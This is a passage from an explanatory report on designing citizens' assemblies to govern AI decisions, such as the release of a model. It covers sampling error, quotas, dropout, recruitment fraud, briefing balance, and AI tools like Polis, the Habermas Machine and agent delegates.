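For a simple random sample of n people from an evenly divided public, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 15 percentage points for 40 people, 10 for 100 and 4 for 503. The assembly could therefore approve the release by 55 votes to 45 even if the public were evenly split. In that case, more than a third of random panels of 100 would produce a majority at least that large for one side or the other. The share would be nearly two thirds for panels of 40, where 55% is a vote of 22 to 18, and less than 3% for panels of 503.

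A random draw can also miss small groups by chance. A group that makes up 2% of the population has a 45% chance of having no member in a simple random draw of 40 people (0.98 to the power of 40), and a 13% chance in a draw of 100. A quota removes this risk if at least one member of the group volunteers. Quotas also reduce the margin of error, but only to the extent that the quota features predict people's opinions. If those features explained a quarter of the variation in opinion, the margin for 100 people would fall from 9.8 percentage points to 8.5.

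Quotas on single features do not guarantee the right combinations either. A panel can have enough young people and enough people without degrees but no young person without a degree. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a panel would need 1,250 members to include every combination of sex and four other features, each with five equal categories, once.

Discussion among members adds a source of error that sampling formulas don't cover. One persuasive member might sway a panel to a decision that another panel with the same make-up would not have reached. Spada and Peixoto therefore compare an assembly to a single group in a medical trial, and say that only running several independent assemblies on the same question could show how much the result depends on the group. They knew of no one who had tried this with panels drawn from one large representative sample.

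Many handbooks recommend that assemblies adopt a proposal only if about 80% of members support it, which leaves a large margin for error. But this rule favours whichever outcome follows a failed vote. On a panel of 100, 21 members could block a release that needed 80 votes, or force it through if refusal needed 80. Requiring 60 votes for release would be more sensible. If the public were evenly divided, only about 3% of random panels would produce 60 or more votes for release, and a mistaken refusal would lapse after six months.

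Some people want heavily affected groups to have more seats than their share of the population would give them. A group that makes up 2% of the population would get two seats out of 100, and two people can hardly convey the range of views within it. Extra seats would help, but they would also give each person in that group more influence over the result, and organisers would have to decide whose harm counts as heavy. Security firms could claim extra seats as easily as hospital patients could. In the release case, patients and hospital staff should have proportional seats and also speak as witnesses. Extra voting seats make sense when a decision affects one group almost exclusively, such as disabled people whose benefits an algorithm will calculate.

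### How many people, and for how long

With a fixed amount of citizens' time, a few people can study the question in depth or many can study it briefly. The fictional British assembly used 6,000 hours, which would give 503 people about 12 hours each.

| Design | Margin of error for opinions at the start | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members for 60 hours | 10 points | Members can question experts and write detailed conditions | Chance and group dynamics can decide a close vote |
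| 503 members for 12 hours | 4 points | Measures how many people prefer each of several fixed options | Little time to check the developer's claims or write new options |
| 40 members for four days, plus a survey of 734 people | 15 points for the members, 4 for the survey | Shows how volunteers differ from other respondents | The survey records opinions from before anyone studied the question |

The margins assume simple random samples in which everyone accepts, so the real errors are larger.

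The third design, which EPFL used, includes a survey that lets outsiders check a panel for more than age and sex. EPFL's weighted lottery reduced the share of graduates from 49% of the volunteers to 37.5% of the panel, which was below their share of the survey respondents. It also raised the share on the political right from 7% to 8%, but 8% of a panel this small is three people. The members wrote 20 proposals. A margin of 15 points is wide for reading those proposals as public opinion.

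For the release case, the best design is an assembly of 100 people, with a survey included with the invitation. Its members need time to write conditions that engineers can apply. The survey should ask how much people trust the developer and whether they would accept the release, so organisers can see whether the volunteers began with unusual opinions.

### How selection fails, and how outsiders can tell

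A low acceptance rate is the earliest warning sign, but a 3% rate with a balanced pool may be better than a 10% rate with a pool full of enthusiasts. Organisers should publish the make-up of the population, the pool and the final panel side by side. The public appears to care about gaps between them. Spada and Peixoto cite an experiment by Germann (2024) in which citizens saw even a slightly less representative panel as significantly less legitimate.

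A carefully selected panel can become less representative when members drop out. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) found that young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less secure housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. They suspect that illness, childcare problems and sudden demands at work are harder to overcome for people with less money. Some organisers pay a complete second panel to attend the first day, while others add members from groups that they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's risk of dropping out from past assemblies, and choose the reserves who would best restore the quotas on average. In their tests, this gave better representation with fewer reserves.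 A difference between the panel as selected and the people present on the last day is a sign that dropout has skewed the assembly.

Ireland's assembly had 99 citizen members, who received expenses but no fee. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, the assembly replaced 53 members over its life, 20 of whom had never attended a meeting. Most of those who withdrew gave personal reasons, such as illness or a change of job, so a fee would not have kept them all. Payment mainly helps people who would lose wages or need childcare, and does little for someone who thinks politics is pointless. Spada and Peixoto say that nobody knows whether much larger payments would introduce new biases. In the release case, the money should come through an independent body, because members might hesitate to refuse a company that pays them directly.

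A 2018 statement by Ireland's Citizens' Assembly explains that a recruiter for the polling company RED C found seven replacement members through friends and family, instead of knocking on doors as the rules required. The assembly's staff discovered this in a random check, but only after the seven had voted on how Ireland should hold referendums. A proposal to extend voting over several days had passed with 51%, so seven votes could have decided it. The chair declared that the assembly's majority view on that question and three others could no longer be determined.

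Lies that people tell about themselves are harder to detect than false recruitment. Irish recruiters asked potential members about campaign work, and a colleague asked again in a follow-up interview. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly member replaced after link to pro-choice group emerges* reports that the assembly still had to replace a man who had once belonged to a pro-choice group. Organisers can check a name, age and address against a register and an identity document at the door, but no document records a person's political opinions. Members of the release assembly should also sign a declaration that they have no financial interest in the developer or its competitors, and lose their seats if it proves false.

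The final draw can be public. The organisers turn the algorithm's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, with some panels appearing more than once. They publish the list without names, but tell each volunteer which entries include them. A volunteer who is in 47 of the entries can see that their chance of selection is 4.7%. Lottery machines then draw three digits in front of an audience, and the panel with that number is selected. Flanigan and colleagues helped to run such a lottery for an assembly in Michigan, with no meaningful loss of fairness. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) later showed that organisers can generally convert a leximin lottery to this format with little loss of fairness, and Baharav and Flanigan found the same for Goldilocks on real data.

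A public draw shows only that the last step of selection was random. It would not have exposed the Irish recruiter, whose acquaintances would have entered the pool like everyone else. To safeguard the earlier steps, a statistical office should draw the addresses, and an auditor with no ties to the developer should ask a random sample of volunteers how they were recruited.

### Does organised participation reach the right people?

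Parry's interviewees often raised a broader criticism, that even well-run assemblies mostly serve the institutions that hold them and citizens who are already active. Parry adds that evidence of how such processes affect policy is modest and unclear. She thinks researchers have focused on improving the processes and neglected the social conditions that determine who can take part.

The makeup of EPFL's panel gives this criticism some support. Its members voted regularly, and most of their households had at least enough money. The organisers present the members' civic engagement as a strength, but it may also mean that the quotas missed people who had given up on politics. A quota for people who rarely vote would be a simple improvement, although few of them may volunteer.

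Defenders can reply that open meetings and consultations attract an even narrower group, since only people who come forward on their own take part. A lottery at least reaches people who would never have come forward, and quotas can reserve seats for them. The figures that Spada and Peixoto collected do not support some people's expectation that more invitations will be accepted once assemblies become a permanent part of government. Acceptance rates were 10% and 7.5% for two Irish assemblies and 3% for a Belgian one, but 44% in Georgia and 17.5% in Bologna, where people had almost no experience of assemblies. Compulsory service would not solve the problem either, since American juries, which are compulsory, still often overrepresent white, older and more educated people.

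Spada and Peixoto would prefer that organisers stop claiming that small assemblies represent everyone. They suggest using these assemblies to include groups that existing institutions neglect, or to prevent organised minorities from dominating a decision. This suits an advisory panel, such as one of patients who depend on small rural hospitals. It is less suitable for a binding decision on the release, because people outside the chosen group could fairly ask why its members should decide for them. The release assembly therefore has to keep trying to represent the whole public, though its organisers can't remove every obstacle. They can pay members and provide childcare, but only an employer or a law can give a night-shift nurse time off to attend.

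## Informing participants and producing decisions that can be carried out

When the release assembly first meets, few of its 100 members will know how the model works or how testers got past its refusals. They have 60 hours to learn enough to decide. Because the process is at L2, they must also produce conditions that engineers can apply as written. Anyone who writes the briefing, picks the experts or edits the draft can influence the result without a vote.

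### From the first meeting to the final text

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford University in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants take a survey, then read balanced briefing materials that experts have checked, discuss the subject in structured small groups and question competing experts before taking a second survey. Members of a citizens' assembly learn about and discuss their subject in much the same way, but then draft a text and vote on it.

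| Step | Who controls it | What would keep it balanced in the release case |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing material | The organisers, who write it | The developer, security firms, hospitals and a critic of the release all read the draft, and the organisers publish their objections |
| Rival experts | The organisers, who invite them | Each side names some of the experts, and members can call others |
| Questions | The members, if the chair lets them choose | The organisers publish every question with its answer, including those that nobody answered |
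| Small groups | The facilitators | Members change groups by lot each day, and facilitators track who has spoken |
| Drafting | Whoever edits the text | Members watch each change, and engineers may say that a condition is unworkable but may not rewrite it |
| Voting | Whoever sets the options and their order | The organisers publish the voting rules before the first meeting |

A briefing can give both sides equal space and still mislead. Suppose the developer writes that the model refuses 99% of attackers' requests. If attackers make a million requests, 10,000 will still succeed. Members need to know how many attempts the testers made, who chose the methods, what the successful attempts would have let an attacker do, and which of these facts the other side disputes.

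Rival experts are most useful when they answer the same question. If an engineer from the developer and an independent security researcher give separate talks, members may remember only the better speaker. If both must say what an attacker could do with the model that he can't already do, members can see where the two disagree and ask each for evidence.

The voting rule can affect the decision as much as the evidence does. Suppose 40 members want to refuse the release, 35 want to allow it in full, and 25 want to restrict it to security firms. A restricted release is the second choice of everyone in the first two groups. If each member votes only for their favourite, refusal wins with 40 votes. But a restricted release would beat refusal by 60 to 40 and a full release by 65 to 35. The assembly should therefore vote on the options in pairs or let members rank them.

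### Three trials in the autumn of 2025

In November 2025, Stanford held an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from India and the United States met online, read a briefing, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance, and some also answered participants' questions. One of the organisations that checked the briefing, the Collective Intelligence Project, was independent of the companies but not of the project, because it also advised the forum, according to the Lab's earlier announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*.

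Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking users directly rather than guessing from their location or language. Neither summary gives percentages or mentions a control group, so they show what participants preferred but not how much deliberation changed their minds.

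A month earlier, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had held a deliberative poll on the Colorado AI Act of 2024. The Lab's overview, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, explains that the act concerned algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots. Participants discussed the use of these algorithms in work, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use them. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The results are in a separate report.

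A control group answers the survey without deliberating, so it shows what would have happened anyway. If organisers survey both groups twice, the effect of the event is

(panel after − panel before) − (control after − control before).

Suppose support for a right to appeal against an algorithm's decision rises from 50% to 62% in the panel, while a news story about a wrongly rejected tenant raises it from 50% to 55% in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for 7 of the 12 points. Such estimates are uncertain when the groups are small. If researchers compared only the final answers and opinion was evenly divided, the 95% margin of error for the difference between panel and control would be about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Surveying the same people twice can reveal smaller effects, but with 52 people, only large ones can be detected.

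The assembly at EPFL also met in November 2025, over two weekends. The EPFL AI Center worked with the University of Geneva and had Demoscan, a Swiss association, design and facilitate the assembly. On the first day, the 40 members agreed rules for their discussions, heard an introduction to AI and met two members of parliament. On the second, they questioned experts and learned through an exercise about inequalities in who gets to speak. By that evening, they had sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day, they narrowed these to five issues, with a working group for each. On the last day, the groups drafted proposals and the whole assembly debated and voted on them, while an editor changed the wording on a screen everyone could see.

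Thirty-nine members completed an exit survey. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before the event, and the change was statistically significant. The report mentions no control group, so the survey cannot show how much of the change the event caused.

| Trial | Participants | Control group | Reported opinions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum on AI agents | 503 in India and the United States | None mentioned | More openness to risky uses if users keep control; no size of shift given | Survey answers, summarised as priorities |
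| National deliberation on AI policies | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | 273 nationally, 67 in Colorado | Left to a separate report | Survey answers about the provisions of a law |
| EPFL assembly | 40 in French-speaking Switzerland | None mentioned | On average, a more favourable view of AI | 20 proposals in the members' own words |

### Opinions, recommendations and rules

A shift in opinion shows a company or government what people think after studying a question. It commits nobody to anything, and participants can only react to options the organisers have written. In a recommendation, participants propose an action, often one the organisers had not thought of, but someone else has to work out the details. A rule specifies who must do what, how to tell whether they have done it, and what happens if they have not.

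In the English translation, one of the EPFL assembly's recommendations to policymakers is to "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI." The aim is clear enough, but a tax authority could not apply it. "Providers" might mean the foreign company that trained a model, the Swiss firm that sells a product built on it, or the employer that installs the product. The foreign company may have no office in Switzerland to bill.

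The authority would then have to count the lost jobs. Suppose a call centre installs an AI system and cuts 40 posts. Fifteen of the staff retire or leave by choice, and 25 lose their jobs. A year later, 12 of the 25 are still unemployed. With a levy of 10,000 francs per job, the call centre would owe 400,000 francs if the authority counts posts, 250,000 if it counts dismissals, or 120,000 if it counts people still out of work. The word "lasting" may point to the lowest figure, but it could equally describe posts that never come back. The call centre may also argue that it lost a big customer and would have cut half the posts anyway. Somebody has to decide who must prove the cause, when the levy starts and who receives the money.

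A levy may not be the best tool. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) uses the political scientist Christopher Hood's division of government tools into information, formal rules, money, and the government's own staff and institutions. The assembly chose money, but a government could pursue the same aim by requiring early notice of job cuts or by running retraining centres itself. An official who made all these choices would have written most of the policy, so the assembly's members should meet again to check whether the draft still does what they intended.

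The Colorado act had much more of what a rule needs. A Future of Privacy Forum briefing explains that it covered anyone who developed or deployed a high-risk AI system, and gave developers and deployers different duties. But a law can still leave important work to officials. In 2026 a working group recommended a new version of the act. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports that this version would have the state's attorney general write the rules on what companies must tell people after an AI system contributes to a decision against them.

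For the release assembly, a recommendation would be "The developer must take strong measures to protect hospitals." Engineers could apply a condition like this one, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

> For 90 days, the developer may give the model only to security firms on a public list. It may release the model more widely once independent testers, using methods the developer has not seen, have made 2,000 attempts to get past the model's refusals and no more than two have succeeded. If the developer breaks this condition, it must withdraw the model within 24 hours.

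Specialists would have to explain what the numbers mean. Two successes in 2,000 attempts is a rate of 0.1%, but by the usual statistical standard the true rate could be around 0.3%. They could also warn that real attackers will invent methods the testers did not try. The members would then decide how much of this risk hospitals should bear.

### From public statements to a trained model

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023, used public views to train a model, an even more specific use than turning them into a rule. It built on constitutional AI, a technique in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers against a principle, and developers use these comparisons to make the model more likely to give answers that fit the principle.

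Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for AI and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online voting tool. They contributed more than 1,100 statements. Staff removed unsuitable statements, merged those that overlapped, and kept those with broad enough support, which they rewrote as instructions for comparing answers. For example, a statement that AI should be accessible to disabled people became an instruction to choose the more accessible answer.

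Only about half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one research model on each constitution and reported that the two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. This was encouraging, but it didn't show whether the model behaved as the participants wanted, because few of them had asked for a better score on that test. The participants also voted without a briefing or discussion, so their principles were closer to first opinions than to the conclusions of an assembly.

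According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one of the public clauses to train a model that it released, so the project had a small but real effect on a product. The project also showed how much power editors have, since participants never voted on the final wording. At EPFL, by contrast, the members saw each change and approved the text.

### Judging cases instead of writing principles

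Principles can attract broad support because people interpret them differently. Nearly everyone on the release assembly could agree that the model should help defenders and refuse attackers, but the developer would still not know what to do about a user who could be either. In the AI & Democracy Foundation's case-law approach, participants judge concrete cases, and their judgments are recorded as precedents.

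Researchers at the University of Washington developed one way to do this. They collect requests people might make to an AI system and ask experts which features of a request could matter. A language model then writes versions of each request with those features changed, and members of the public judge how the system should respond to each version. In the release case, a hospital's technician might ask the model to find weaknesses in the hospital's network. In a second version, he has no proof that he works there. In a third, he has proof but wants a working attack program as well as a list of weaknesses. If most members think the model should help in the first version and refuse in the third, their judgment of the second shows how much proof they expect.

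Cases reveal disagreements that general wording hides and give engineers examples to test a model against. But real requests will differ from the recorded ones, so someone has to decide which precedent is closest. Whoever selects the cases can also steer the result, for instance by including many about worried hospital technicians and few about criminals posing as technicians. The assembly should therefore use cases to test its conditions before the final vote, and attach its judgments on those cases to the text as a guide to what the assembly meant.

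### What changes people's minds, and for how long

Deliberation can change opinions substantially. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 523 Americans. Support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21% after they considered the cost. The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 most partisan proposals. *DeliberationBench* notes that such shifts tend to happen with complex policies, not with symbolic questions tied to people's identity.

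It is harder to tell which part of the process is responsible. Organisers can isolate the effect of the whole event by randomly assigning people to a panel or a control group, as Stanford did at some of the online events in *Beyond Polarization* (2026). But if the control group receives neither a briefing nor a discussion, the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from each.

One remedy is to survey people more often. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors as a test case. The organizers surveyed the panel before giving them any information, after they studied the subject, and again after three days of deliberation. The surveys show when opinions changed, but some changes during deliberation may have come from people still thinking about what they had read.

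A deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, used a stronger design. Half of the participants discussed an airport's expansion first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, while the other half did the reverse. This let researchers compare people who had discussed a subject with people who had prepared for it but not yet discussed it. Discussion changed views on revenue sharing considerably, but it had little effect on views about the airport, which local people had argued about for years. Most members of the release assembly will not have argued about model releases before, so its discussions could have a large effect.

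Private reflection also contributes. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared participants who reflected with an AI's guidance before a group discussion with others who did a static exercise and with a control group. Overall, opinions moved by almost the same amount in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), but the AI's guidance made some of the change happen earlier, before the discussion. The researchers acknowledge that this early change could come from careful thought or from steering by the AI. Since all three groups held discussions, the experiment cannot show what reflection would have done alone.

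Transcripts may help explain why individual delegates change their views. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025) presents a method that reconstructs each delegate's views over time and links changes of vote to particular moments in the debate. These links are useful clues, but a delegate may have changed her mind outside the debate, such as during a break.

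There is less evidence on whether these changes last. About a year after America in One Room, researchers surveyed the participants and a control group again. The two groups differed in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement among the participants. Deliberation can therefore have effects that last a year, but this does not prove that people kept their new opinions on immigration or bonds. None of the three 2025 trials has yet shown that its participants' views of AI lasted.

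Whether members' opinions last matters less for the release decision than it would in an election, because the assembly votes once. Surveying the members six months later would still be useful. If many regretted their vote even though the facts had not changed, the discussions had probably put too much pressure on them.

### How failures show

Vague text is the easiest failure to find. Before the final vote, organisers can give each condition to two engineers separately and ask what they would build. If their answers differ, the condition needs clearer wording. Members sometimes choose vague words deliberately because they cannot agree. They should then vote on the disagreement so that the developer does not decide it for them.

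A one-sided briefing is harder to detect, because participants cannot notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. Members of EPFL's assembly rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But EPFL, which develops AI, had organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied the main expert. The two politicians who spoke came from the Centre and the Greens, and the report names none from Switzerland's two largest parties. By the end, members on average viewed AI more favourably, and they proposed lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. They may have reached these views for good reasons, and they also called for levies, audits and copyright protection, which an AI laboratory would be unlikely to suggest. Even so, a high rating from the audience is weak evidence of balance, and an organiser with a stake in the subject should let its critics choose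 some of the speakers.

Only the developer will have some facts, such as how often its own staff got past the model's refusals. The published list of questions would show this dependence. If only the developer could answer most of the questions on which members changed their minds, the assembly effectively decided on the developer's word. Members can make the release conditional on an independent test, or withhold approval until they receive the facts.

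Conclusions can also go out of date. Participants in Stanford's national deliberation discussed the Colorado act in October 2025. According to the Colorado Attorney General, a new law in May 2026 repealed the act's provisions and re-enacted them with different requirements, which take effect in January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that companies that use the algorithms no longer have to write a detailed risk-management policy or a long impact assessment. Companies also get 60 days to correct a violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Member Comparison Final CAIA Revisions* (2026). Participants' views on what patients or tenants deserve may still be useful, but those on the abandoned duties no longer apply to current law.

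A new model can make an assembly's conclusions outdated even faster. The release assembly should therefore approve only the version that the testers examined, and list the events that would end the approval, such as further training or the discovery of a new way to bypass the model's refusals. If one of these events occurs, the developer should suspend access until the members have met again and seen the new test results.

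## Using AI tools in deliberation and guarding against manipulation

The release assembly has room for only 100 people, but its organisers could also invite comments from the whole country. If 20,000 comments arrived and each took two minutes to read, one person would need about four months of full-time work to read them all, longer than the developer's deadline allows. An AI system could sort them much faster, but software that sorts and condenses people's words can influence the result as much as a human editor can.

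### What the tools are for

The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reviewed 50 cases from 22 countries in which organisers of public participation used AI. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, the most widespread tools sort contributions, answer participants' questions or translate, and governments mostly use them in pilots and one-off projects. The cases below come from its chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*.

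| Limit | Tool | Case | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Transcription | Belgium's 2023 citizens' panel on AI transcribed its discussions automatically, which saved facilitators much of the time they spend on notes | Correct the record |
| Size | Automatic facilitation | In Chile in 2021, 514 people met online for three days while a program shared out speaking time | Find out why somebody is silent |
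| Language | Machine translation | The Conference on the Future of Europe took contributions in all 24 official languages of the European Union | Check terms that have no exact equivalent |
| Labour of reading | Sorting and summarising | Cambridge, in England, analysed residents' comments on a neighbourhood design code in about half the usual time | Decide which comments matter |

The case for automating facilitation is strongest in large deliberations. Practitioners recommend discussion groups of six to eight people, so the 503 participants in Stanford's forum on AI agents would have needed between 63 and 84 human facilitators if they had all met at once.

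The savings in reading time are less certain. Cambridge's own team estimated its figure, which covers speed but not accuracy. The OECD also warns that its cases do not represent all uses of AI in participation, and that no digital tool can repair a weak link between participation and decisions. For example, a developer could still ignore an assembly's report even if it were translated well.

### How Polis groups people and ranks statements

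Polis, an online voting tool, lets large numbers of people take part in a consultation and reduces the work of reading their contributions. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Anthropic used it to collect principles for a model. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), the Finnish innovation agency Sitra used it in 2024 to consult more than 18,000 people.

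The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and places each person as a point on a flat map. Finally, it divides the points into groups using k-means clustering. This assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

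*It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that the software allows at most five groups and that choosing the right number can be complicated even in good conditions. If a moderator removes a statement, its votes become zeros and no longer shape the map. In the study, restarting the analysis from different random points produced exactly the same grouping in 97.8% of cases. The groups are therefore stable, but that doesn't show they match real divisions in society. A flat map can also hide a disagreement that cuts across the main ones.

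Polis then looks for statements that appeal to every group. It gives each statement this score:

score = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The added numbers keep a statement with very few votes from reaching the top. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the group contributes 2/3 instead of 1.

Suppose 1,000 people fall into a group of 900 and a group of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

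| Statement | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 855 agree (95%) | 10 agree (10%) | 86.5% | 856/902 × 11/102 = 0.10 |
| Y | 630 agree (70%) | 70 agree (70%) | 70% | 631/902 × 71/102 = 0.49 |

X wins a majority vote easily, but Y has nearly five times its score. The product gives the small group as much influence as the large one, so a statement can't do well if one group rejects it. This makes the score useful for finding proposals that opponents might agree on.

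The score would be a poor rule for the final decision. A hundred people who coordinated their votes could form a group of their own and drive down the score of any statement they disliked, and false identities would make this easier. The score also hides some differences. A statement with 98% support in one group and 50% in the other would score about 0.49, like Y, although the second group is evenly split. Organisers also can't compare scores between conversations, because 70% support in every group gives 0.49 with two groups but only 0.17 with five.

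### The Habermas Machine

Polis can rank only the statements that participants have written. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* a system that writes new ones. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that fair argument makes collective decisions legitimate. It works with small groups of about five people:

1. Each person writes an opinion on a question.
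2. A language model reads the opinions and writes several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model, trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank these statements.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. It compares the statements in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others. If there is no such statement because the majorities run in a circle, it gives way on the weakest majorities.
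5. Members criticise the winning statement, the system writes revised versions in the same way, and members judge the result.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain and included a virtual citizens' assembly. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, a modest advantage. The OECD notes that the system also improved clarity, informativeness and fairness. Views within groups tended to converge. The more successful statements took account of the minority's criticisms while respecting the majority's position.

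The machine does not check facts or keep people to the subject. If all five members wrongly believed that nobody had ever got past the model's refusals, it could produce a well-written statement that repeated the error. Members also write to the machine instead of speaking to one another. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) raises the concern that generated statements like these may win approval because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. Showing the draft to two engineers, as the release assembly would with its own conditions, could expose such vagueness.

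### Generative social choice and its guarantee to minorities

A single statement of common ground can leave out a minority's view entirely. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead produce a short list of statements and assign each person to one of them. A language model predicts how much each person would like a statement, and writes new statements that a chosen number of people would like as much as possible.

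Suppose the release assembly has 100 members and the list has five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. The process first generates the statement that a group of 20 members would like best, scored by how much the least satisfied of the 20 likes it. It assigns those 20 to the statement, then repeats the step with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

This protects any group of at least 20 members who share a view. If some statement would satisfy everyone in the group to a certain level, at least one of them will be assigned a statement they like at least that much. When the process first assigns a statement to anyone in the group, all of its members are still waiting, so the process could choose the statement they share. If it chooses a different one, that statement must satisfy the 20 people assigned to it at least as well, including anyone from the group.

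The guarantee ensures a good statement for only one member of the group, and the other 19 may get worse ones. It does not apply to a group of only 19 people. The proof also assumes that the language model predicts preferences perfectly and always finds the best statement. Lazar and Manuali report that in a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", while the other 16% rated it lower.

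Five statements may also conflict, with one calling for release and another for refusal, so the assembly still has to decide. The method suits an early stage of the assembly, when members need to know the main positions before they argue about them and vote.

### What happened in Camden

Camden, a London borough, was the first council to try Waves, a model of public deliberation that alternates between large numbers of people online and a small panel. The British think tank Demos leads the project with a grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes the trial, which asked residents about care for adults who are old, ill or disabled.

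In autumn 2025, more than 1,200 residents spent an average of 11 minutes online saying what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for assemblies, drew a panel of 50 from nearly 800 volunteers, and 41 took part. The panel heard from experts and proposed 71 actions. More than 550 residents then commented on the emerging findings, and 30 panel members returned to write what they expected from the council, the government and others. The panel had decided that 73% support would count as consensus, and every set of expectations received between 83% and 97%.

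The AI tools contributed less than the plan intended:

- Remesh, the survey platform, predicts how people would vote on statements they have not seen. The council did not use these predictions because it had technical questions that the supplier never resolved.
- PSi runs audio discussions in small groups and knocks out the ideas with the fewest votes. With 71 ideas, each discussion lasted only ten minutes and each person heard only some of the ideas. The council concluded that the final ranking lacked depth.
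- KnowMore answers questions from a fixed library of trusted documents. Hardly anyone used it.

The panel held its last sessions only on Zoom. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) attributes the scale of the trial to outreach and trusted local organisations, and says the council still prefers to meet people in person or to combine in-person and online meetings.

The trial also tested whether small groups could deliberate without a human facilitator. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, one of the organisers reports that some groups sat in silence at first, even though the software prompted people who had not spoken. The groups improved with practice, and between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views. But one participant noticed two others who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. A high average can hide people like these, so the release assembly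 should keep human facilitators, of whom it needs only 13 to 17 for its 100 members.

Camden's delivery budget was £31,500, excluding staff and evaluation costs. That is at most £21 for each of the roughly 1,500 residents who took part, but most of them answered a short survey and never deliberated. The trial made it cheap to collect opinions, but it didn't show that software can make deep discussion cheap.

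### Agents that stand in for people

A more radical way to include more people is to give each person an AI agent that deliberates for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 Americans. All the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the result.

Each participant took part in three processes, in random order, to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. In another, the participants joined the discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average, the agents 6.9 and the single system 6.1.

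The researchers say the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion, based on one questionnaire. When participants compared the three processes directly, the agents closed only about 58% of the gap (0.33 out of 0.57 in standardised units). The direct discussion was also unusual because the other four speakers were AI systems playing invented people. Participants were evenly split on whether agents would be better than a discussion with other humans.

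The study's test of fidelity is its weakest part. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. But people may be satisfied with an agent that sounds reasonable even if it concedes a point they would have defended. A stronger test would have people and their agents hear the same arguments separately and then vote on the same proposals. The people would also need to vote twice, because an agent can't match someone more closely than that person matches their own earlier answers.

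Agents also create new inequalities. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied how the agents behaved and which model they used. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their demands in numbers or spoke later. Those built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than the others, and those built on Mistral's model had less. So people who knew which instructions worked, or could choose a better model, would have more power than their neighbours.

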